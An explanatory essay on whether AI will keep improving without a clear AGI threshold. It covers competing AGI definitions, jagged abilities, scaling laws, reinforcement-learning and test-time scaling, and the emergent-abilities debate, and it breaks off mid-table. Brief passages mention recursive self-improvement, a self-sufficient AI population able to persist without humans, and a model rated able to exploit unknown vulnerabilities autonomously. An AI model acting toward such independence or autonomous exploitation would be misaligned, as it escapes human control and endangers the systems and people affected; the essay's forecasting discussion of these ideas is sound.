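# Whether AI will keep improving without a threshold of general intelligence, and what that means for society

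## What does it mean for AI to keep improving without a threshold?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make computers do things that require intelligence in people. Most of its recent progress has come from neural networks, and since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the best known of these have been language models, which have become more capable each year. Many of the people who build them expect these gains to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and treat its arrival as a dividing line in history. Others doubt that such a line exists. They expect AI to keep improving and society to keep adapting, without any particular day on which things changed. The disagreement matters to anyone who has to prepare, but it is hard to state clearly because people use the same words for several different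 claims.

### Neural networks, language models and agents

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training rather than by hand. Developers feed the network an example, a formula called the loss measures how far its output is from the right answer, and an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process repeats a great many times with new examples. The finished parameters reflect whatever regularities in the data helped to lower the loss, and developers usually cannot tell from them what the network has learned.

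A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word in a passage of text. To predict the word after "the capital of Mongolia is", the network needs a fact, and to predict the last line of a worked sum, it needs something that does the job of arithmetic. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that next-word prediction requires world knowledge as well as grammar, so people can ask the model for an open-ended range of things. Developers then train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task and makes similar attempts more likely.

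Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps to finish a task. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, described how models use tools in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in 2025. A language model can only output text, but OpenAI's o3 could set off a web search by writing a particular keyword, and could run code and open files in a similar way. Earlier models had tools too, but OpenAI had trained o3 to use them well. Language models on their own were at best mediocre at chess, for instance, whereas a competent agent can download a chess engine and play better than any person. Finishing a task does not change the model's parameters, however, so if one user helps an agent solve a problem, the next user with the same problem may have to give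 the same help.

### Three claims that often run together

"AI will keep improving without a threshold" can mean any of the following:

- Continued improvement: the capabilities of AI will go on rising.
- No break in capability: there is no single level at which what AI can do changes abruptly.
- No break in effects: there is no single level at which the consequences for society change abruptly.

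AI capability may rise without a sudden jump, it may keep rising, and its effects on society may arrive gradually. Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false. Imagine a country that lets firms file tax returns without a human check once software makes mistakes in fewer than one return in fifty. Suppose a tax agent improves a little each month until its error rate falls just below that limit, then never improves again. Only the first claim is true, because improvement has ended and thousands of human checkers lose their work in the same month. If a single release instead turns a useless agent into a nearly perfect one, progress then stops, and firms take fifteen years to reorganise around it, only the claim about gradual effects is true. If the leap comes in one release, firms act on it at once, and later models are better still, only the claim about continued improvement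 is true.

The three claims also call for different evidence. Continued improvement is an uncertain forecast. Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes Google DeepMind researchers, who wrote that it will remain difficult to predict when progress will level off, and at what capability. Finding out whether capability has breaks requires measurement. The claim about effects depends at least as much on institutions as on the technology, and it is the one that most writers who reject the idea of an AGI threshold care about.

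### What people mean by AGI

In *agi (disambiguation)* (jasmi.news, 2025), the technology writer Jasmine Sun credits the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg with bringing the term AGI into use in 2002. Goertzel needed a book title and a name that would set his small community apart from "narrow" AI, meaning programs that did one thing, such as play backgammon. By AGI he meant, loosely, systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could solve varied problems and learn to solve ones unknown when they were built. OpenAI's 2018 definition drops self-understanding and adds a comparison with humans at paid work, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

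Narayanan and Kapoor sort such definitions into types according to what they refer to, and they have an objection to each.

OpenAI's definition concerns AI's effect on the world. So does the "employment test" of the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who proposed to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The definition in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is cruder. By Sun's account, it equated AGI with systems able to earn $100 billion in profits. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are themselves interested in effects, think OpenAI's definition is potentially very useful, but they object in AI Snake Oil that it describes the state of the world and not a property of an AI system. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society allows it to run large experiments on people, which society should not and will not do. Testing the system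 alone in a laboratory therefore can't show whether it meets the definition. That becomes clear only after the technology has spread, which is too late for the definition to help anyone anticipate the effects.

Other definitions concern inner workings. Goertzel's leans this way, and a version he wrote with Cassio Pennachin goes further, requiring the program to have "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Nobody knows how to observe such things directly, so researchers use behaviour as a proxy, as in the Turing test, where a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Engineers then build systems that pass without the inner qualities the test was meant to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor set this type of definition aside because they do not care about internals for their own sake. That seems reasonable for questions about the economy, but less so for the question of whether an AI system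 deserves moral consideration.

By far the most common definitions of AGI are based on measured behaviour. Google (2025) defines AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and in practice people use benchmarks to test whether a system meets such a standard. Narayanan and Kapoor object that benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that score well on them but aren't necessarily useful.

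A case from 2026 partly supports this complaint. François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and he designs his ARC-AGI tests around puzzles that people find easy and that do not appear in a model's training data. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive environments. According to R&D World, Claude Opus 4.6 had led an earlier ranking with a score of 0.50%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September 2026, or 62.7% without OpenAI's own software for managing what the model carries forward from step to step. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, called the result a step change in capability but said that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI, because the test environments are bounded and deterministic, unlike the real world.

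Some of the confusion also comes from conflating generality with level of intelligence, which Agüera y Arcas tells Musser are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Judged by generality alone, AGI arrived years ago, and he and Peter Norvig said so in 2023. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, does not think today's systems qualify, because a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first.

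### Jaggedness

For a long time, the differences between definitions of general intelligence hardly mattered. But AI's abilities are jagged, far above people's on some tasks and below them on others, so it may meet some definitions long before others. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, observes in a 2026 essay that if AI had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

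Some laboratories' models can overcome a weakness that remains almost total in others. In results that ARC Prize had published by November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first ARC-AGI test, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third, although human testers had shown that people can solve every environment in the third test. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 97% and 100% on that test.

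Raw scores can also make ability look more uneven than it is. TechSpot compared Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, with its 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. Few individuals, if any, would come near 57% on Humanity's Last Exam, so the lower score does not show that the model is worse than people at answering such questions. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a better example of uneven ability in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, at the start of 2026. She noted that Claude Opus 4.5 surpassed human experts on one-off tasks but could not run a profitable vending machine, which she attributed to weak long-term memory and an inability to learn on the job.

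Jaggedness is evidence against a single level at which AI becomes "general" in every respect at once, but it is compatible with sudden gains in a particular ability. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 looks like one of these gains.

### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, several commentators suggested that AGI had arrived. Sceptics usually replied that nobody agrees on what AGI means. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was true but irrelevant. If AGI were so momentous, they asked in AI Snake Oil, shouldn't its arrival be obvious?

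They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as the goal of the Manhattan Project because its success was obvious once it exploded and its effects were immediate. It helped end the war quickly and then changed relations between states. AGI, they argue, has neither property. No level of capability has special significance, so there is nothing to observe. The economic effects depend on new products, trained workers, reorganised firms and new laws, which took decades in the case of electricity. Because a system's capabilities are so loosely linked to its effects, people could tell only in retrospect that it had been transformative. A company's announcement that it has achieved AGI therefore gives businesses and policymakers nothing to act on.

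AI could still matter a great deal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against the term "AGI" but weaker against thresholds in general. Part of it rests on a distinction between capability and power: people decide what an AI system may do, so no level of capability by itself puts it beyond control. This premise depends on future human choices, so it can be doubted. The two also concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. They accept that such a loop might cause discontinuities, and they want early warning systems for it. They respond that definitions of AGI do not capture the loop, since either could exist without the other, but this leaves open whether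 the loop itself is a threshold.

Some of their evidence has also aged. In 2025 they noted that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that by September 2026 OpenAI was showing a video in which Astra booked a tennis court while it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game. A demonstration is far from general adoption, so the case for slow effects still holds. But the gap between general capability and usable products seems to be shrinking.

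### Specific milestones, or one rough marker?

Toner also wants to retire the term "AGI", for a different reason. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The vagueness did no harm when AI was far from all of them, because everyone understood the general direction the speaker meant. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so one listener thinks of o3 with tools, another of AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third of a conscious artificial brain.

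Her remedy depends on what the speaker wants to say. Someone who means only that AI has far to go can say that, or say "superintelligence", which is still distant enough to serve as a direction. Someone who predicts a change of phase should name the milestone that would trigger it, and explain why. Her candidates include:

- fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion
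- AI as adaptable as people, which could lead to massive and permanent job loss
- AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else
- AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain it, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. In early 2026, she thought this might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

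Toner, Cotra, Narayanan and Kapoor all distrust the term AGI, but they disagree about thresholds. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to look for one. Toner thinks there may be several and that people should say which they mean. Cotra disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about how quickly AI will be adopted. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist, while they expect adoption across the wider economy to take decades.

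Others still find AGI useful as a marker for planning. Google DeepMind organised its 2025 paper on safety around it, as a starting point for discussing how to monitor progress and prepare. In July of that year, the computer scientist David Duvenaud and colleagues held a workshop on "post-AGI" civilisation to discuss how societies should get ready, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. The reasoning is presumably that preparation takes years and has to start before anyone can specify the final system, and that a shared word helps engineers, economists and officials plan for roughly the same future. Sun, who regards AGI as more a worldview than a technology, expects to keep using the term as shorthand. A vague marker seems good enough for deciding to prepare, but not for a rule or contract that depends on whether somebody has reached AGI.

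### The word in autumn 2026

That difficulty became public on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to judge for themselves, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Accounts of the company's own position differ. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI considers the model the likely onset of AGI, whereas *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one of its founders thinks AGI* (Horne, 2026) said the company was not officially calling it AGI. A press report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) says that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler called it a marketing term. A year earlier,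 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super-useful term" (Fortune, 2025).

Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it lacked a creative spark and did nothing he could not do himself, only faster. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch. The omission is awkward because OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) had already criticized the term itself as a vague signifier that helps executives avoid accountability while they collect investment and public money.

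OpenAI did act on a narrower threshold at the same launch. Astra was the first model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. Fried explains that a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Once OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach that level, it slowed the release to add safety tests, and it limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

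## Why do neural networks get better when they are scaled up?

People expect AI to keep improving largely because of a pattern that researchers first measured across a wide range of sizes in 2020. When developers train a larger language model on more text with more compute (the amount of calculation), its predictions improve by an amount that they can estimate in advance. The formulas for this pattern, called scaling laws, describe the loss, which measures prediction error. They do not directly describe useful abilities, and a growing share of recent progress has come from other sources, which have their own scaling patterns.

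### The first scaling laws

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always assigned it one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

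In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Transformers are the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. The loss followed a power law in model size, with each doubling of the parameters cutting it by about 5%, as long as the model had enough data and compute. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when the team varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40.

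Under a power law, returns diminish but never suddenly end. Each further 5% reduction in loss takes twice as many parameters as the one before. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the largest sizes they tested, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Developers could also use the law to decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Large models released over the next two years broadly fitted this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

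Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that such models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Part of the disagreement with Kaplan's team came from the training schedule. Developers make smaller adjustments to a model's parameters as a run goes on, and Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run. A model partway through a long run performs worse than one whose schedule was set to finish at that point, so Kaplan's team underestimated how well models do with less text.

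Hoffmann's team then tested the new advice by training a model called Chinchilla. It used about as much compute as Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects, it scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher.

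Developers no longer follow this balance exactly, because it minimises only the cost of training. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so it can be worth training one for much longer than the formula recommends. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes main training runs with 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter (one that the network uses for a given token), compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

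### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one formula to all their runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
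- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.
- A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so multiplying both N and D by ten raises compute a hundredfold, from about 5.9 × 10^23 operations to 5.9 × 10^25.

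| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.6900 | 1.6900 |
| Loss from limited size, A/N^α | 0.0835 | 0.0382 |
| Loss from limited text, B/D^β | 0.1632 | 0.0856 |
| Reducible loss (the two terms above) | 0.2467 | 0.1238 |
| Total loss | 1.9367 | 1.8138 |

The part of the loss that training can reduce falls by half, but the total loss falls by only 6%. The smaller model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens, compared with 6.1 for the larger model and 5.4 for an ideal predictor. Another hundredfold increase would roughly halve the reducible part again.

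The formula's constants needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. Much of the error came from rounding the exponents. The fitting program had also stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team later confirmed, and the error margins it produced were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

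With the new constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366), the same hundredfold increase lowers the reducible loss from 0.157 to 0.069, or 44% of its starting value. It still roughly halves, and the corrected formula agrees better with the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann's team used. But the estimate of the reducible loss left in a Chinchilla-sized model is more than a third lower than with the original constants. Estimates of the remaining room for improvement that rely on E are therefore rough.

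Scaling laws have also passed a stricter test by predicting the final loss of a training run before it happened. According to the notes for Marin's openly released model *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, its developers registered a forecast in advance for a run with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. They fitted the law to smaller runs, using 300 times less compute than the large one, and predicted its final loss to within 0.2%.

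Nobody has a settled explanation of why the loss follows a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges. Theory suggests roughly how each term might behave, but the exponents come from fitting the data. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend at larger scales, which they left out of their formula. The laws are therefore good for planning the next model but less reliable far beyond the sizes anyone has tried.

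### From loss to abilities

A developer who knows the loss of a future model may still not know what the model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, and a useful ability may affect very few of them. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern began in 2020, compares a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" after a woman's name with one that always gets it right. Any reader would notice the difference at once, but the essay estimates that it changes the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character (bits are another unit of loss).

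Measurements of how scale affects performance on specific tasks are mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear law in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could reverse the trend. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), scores averaged over many tasks rise smoothly, but individual tasks may improve, level off or get worse as models grow. Researchers also dispute whether some abilities appear abruptly.

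Loss is a better guide to a model's capabilities when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with equal loss had similar capabilities even when they differed in size and design, provided they had learned from the same data. A laboratory that scales up a training method it has used before can therefore expect its next model to be better in general, but it has much less basis for promising that the model will do a particular job.

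### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern wrote the essay in response to GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2. GPT-3's loss was about what the scaling laws predicted, but it could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that this ability would appear at that size.

The scaling hypothesis is a proposed explanation for such results. It holds that intelligence comes from simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. In the strong version, once researchers have a design that scales, they can just train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind at the time, scale matters, but researchers still have to find the right algorithm for each part of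 the job.

The hypothesis goes beyond the observed laws by giving a reason to think that better prediction leads to understanding. Early in training, a model learns how common each letter is, which cuts its error from 8 bits per character to around 5. Learning spelling and punctuation cuts it to 3 or 4, and learning how words go together cuts it to about 2. To do better, the model has to keep track of which characters in a story have died, or work out that ice cream in a freezer will not melt. People manage roughly 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern argues that the gap between a good model and a person consists largely of cases that require reasoning.

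A network at first memorises answers, because they are easy to learn that way. With enough examples of addition, though, a table of sums takes up more of the network than a general method for adding, so further training shifts the network towards the general method.

This argument shows what perfect prediction would require, but it is weaker as a forecast. It does not establish that training will get there at an affordable cost, and it can't be used to predict which ability will appear at which loss. Gwern raised similar doubts, noting that a model might need more text than exists, or might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He wrote that the argument alone "never struck me as convincing", and that results had changed his mind.

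His later predictions have been fairly accurate. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022 and annotated since, he expected scaling to continue, $10 million training runs to become ordinary, and video generation to be the next problem solved. He says his most important wrong prediction was that the large technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He also expected the largest vision models to resist deliberately misleading images without special research, but this was still unproven in 2025.

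The strong version has held up better than the view, common in 2020, that making models larger would soon stop improving them. But it doesn't fully explain the last two years. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training on text, or pre-training, although more pre-training compute still helps. Each GPT model used to take about a hundred times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor.

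### Scaling reinforcement learning

The most important of these later techniques is reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the model's answers, as in mathematics and programming. Its share of compute has grown quickly, with a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time studying how the gains grow. They measured the share of problems a model gets right, which cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

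R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the success rate after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is now the ceiling that the rate approaches, C_mid is the compute that yields half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times C_mid yields 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times C_mid yields 99%.

Khatri and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted a curve to its performance over the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the curve closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. The ceiling on performance depended on the method. Computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and larger models had higher ceilings. A plateau in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement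 learning in general can't produce further gains. Some methods that looked better with little compute were worse with a lot, so small-scale comparisons are risky.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows log-linear gains, in which each doubling of training steps adds about the same number of percentage points, and Microsoft AI reports the same pattern over thousands of steps. These results are compatible with an S-curve, since the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive both shapes as approximations to the same process, and find that how well the two curves predict later training depends on the data and the subject. The evidence for reinforcement learning also covers a shorter range than the evidence for pre-training. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated reinforcement learning results by a factor of two, while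 Marin extrapolated pre-training results by a factor of 300.

Researchers also disagree about what reinforcement learning does to a model. It may teach the model new ways of reasoning, or it may make the model do more often what it could already do occasionally. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after 200 steps of training on mathematics. Most commonly, the trained model solved more problems than the original with one attempt at each but fewer with 1,024, which fits the second view. But on a task called BoxNet, where the original rarely succeeded, training raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024.

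They also sorted the answers by strategy. After training, the model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of 16 samples from the original model. Sixteen samples are too few to prove that the original model could never have found those strategies.

In Cheng's experiments, performance outside mathematics rose on some tests and fell on others, and the scores of two model families often moved in opposite directions after the same training. Meta, by contrast, reports steady gains on tasks that Muse Spark had not seen in training. Cheng's models had at most 14 billion parameters and were trained for far fewer steps than the companies' models, so the results may not carry over to the leading systems. But they suggest that gains in one subject will not automatically spread to the rest.

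### More compute at the time of answering

A trained model can also do better if it does more computation before it answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways of using this extra computation. The model can write a longer chain of intermediate steps, as reasoning models do. It can write many complete answers, from which a vote or a checker selects one. Or it can search among partial answers and continue the promising ones. These methods fail in different ways, so a score means little unless it is reported with how the model used its computation.

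The effect of repeated attempts is the easiest to calculate. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time, its chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p were 3.8% for every problem, a thousand attempts would make success almost certain on each. The original model in the BoxNet experiment averaged 3.8%, but it solved only 34% of the problems in 1,024 attempts because its success rate varied widely between problems. It could solve some fairly often, but most almost never. For the problems a model almost never solves, more attempts are a poor substitute for a better model. Even when one of a thousand answers is right, a person or an automated check still has to identify it.

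How well a model solves problems depends on both its size and how long it spends answering. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models on the same kinds of problem at different sizes. Success rates fell exponentially as the problems grew, but the problem size at which this happened increased as a power law in the number of parameters. The length of correct answers also rose as a power law in problem size, so harder problems take more computation even when a model can solve them.

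The main drawback of longer reasoning compared with training is that it costs extra on every question, whereas a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every user. Meta therefore added a penalty for thinking time to Muse Spark's training. On some tests the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems in far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further. Meta also lets several agents work on a problem in parallel, which uses more compute but keeps the user's wait about the same.

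### Better algorithms

Researchers also find ways to get the same performance from less compute. They usually measure the improvement by how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Meta, for example, fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and concluded that its new recipe could match the capability of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

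Estimates of progress across the whole field vary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of 3 times a year and cites estimates of up to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 4 to 8 times a year from two families of Meta's models, but its widest 95% interval runs from 1 (no progress) to 10. Progress of several times a year seems likely, but the estimates are too uncertain to rely on an exact number.

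The source of the gains is also unclear. Genewein and colleagues attribute them largely to many small changes that add up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead traces 88% of the gains that it reconstructs, at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers and the shift from Kaplan's balance of model size and training text to Hoffmann's. Both changes help more at larger scales. If that is right, the gains from better algorithms depend partly on having more compute, and a laboratory with a small budget gains less from the same discoveries. But Microsoft AI found that the apparent benefits of new techniques often shrink as compute grows, so its researchers test each change on a series of increasingly large models before adopting it.

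Genewein and colleagues combine algorithms and hardware into a single quantity, effective compute. Each year, compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware by a factor of about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by a factor of about 3. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute grows a hundredfold in two years, roughly the increase that halved the reducible loss in the worked example. The comparison is loose because much of the new hardware serves users instead of training the next model. The growth also depends on data, money and electricity keeping up.

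The larger uncertainty is how effective compute turns into ability. Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities. If each equal step in ability requires multiplying compute by the same factor, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. If ability instead grows in proportion to compute, it also grows exponentially. They do not think anyone can give a definitive answer yet.

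## Do new abilities arrive suddenly or gradually?

A language model's average prediction error falls smoothly as developers scale up its training, but its score on a particular task can stay near zero through several model sizes and then rise sharply. If these jumps are real, a developer may release a model with an ability that nobody expected. If they result from how researchers score the task, better measurements should give some warning.

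### The original claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones could not have predicted it. They gathered published results for five families of models and plotted the scores against training compute. Each prompt contained a few worked examples followed by a new problem for the model to solve. On eight tests, scores stayed near random guessing until the models reached a certain size, then rose well above chance.

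On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite a sharper rise for three-digit addition alone, from 1% with 6 billion parameters to 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

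Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings in context, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, without a major change in design. A failure at one size is therefore weak evidence that a larger model will fail too.

However, the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not, possibly because its training data was better. Some jumps also depend on how people use a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Wei and colleagues found that such prompting helped with mathematical word problems only in models with around 100 billion parameters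 or more.

### The mirage reply

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that scoring rules had produced the sudden jumps in measured ability. Exact matching, for example, gives no credit for a five-digit answer with four correct digits. If the chance of getting each digit right rises smoothly, the chance of getting all five right stays low for longer and then climbs steeply.

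"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how performance is measured, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped between the smaller models and the largest. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens needed changing, performance improved smoothly. A larger set of test questions also showed that the small models did slightly better than chance, which a short test was too coarse to detect.

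In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified appeared under two scoring rules, exact matching and a multiple-choice rule that gives full marks if the model ranks the right option first. For the language model LaMDA, replacing the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answers, made the jumps disappear. The researchers could also create apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough rule.

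Any pass mark can make steady improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result of a pass-or-fail test as the probability that an underlying score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the pass mark is 70. As its average score rises in equal steps from 60 to 65, 70 and 75, its pass rate goes from 2% to 16%, 50% and 84%.

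Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens can be too generous. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 may have only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. They also think the automatic screen for jumps in BIG-Bench was too strict. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have an "emergence score" of 8.5, far below the cutoff of 100. On a few tasks, including modular arithmetic, Wei and colleagues had found sharp gains even with partial credit. The mirage explanation is convincing for long arithmetic answers, but it doesn't account for every sharp gain.

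### Small gains on long tasks

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has to complete many steps. Suppose a task has k steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is p^k. To find the number of steps that the agent completes half the time, set p^k = 0.5 and take logarithms:

k = ln 0.5 / ln p

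| Chance of getting each step right | Success on a 50-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 6.6 |
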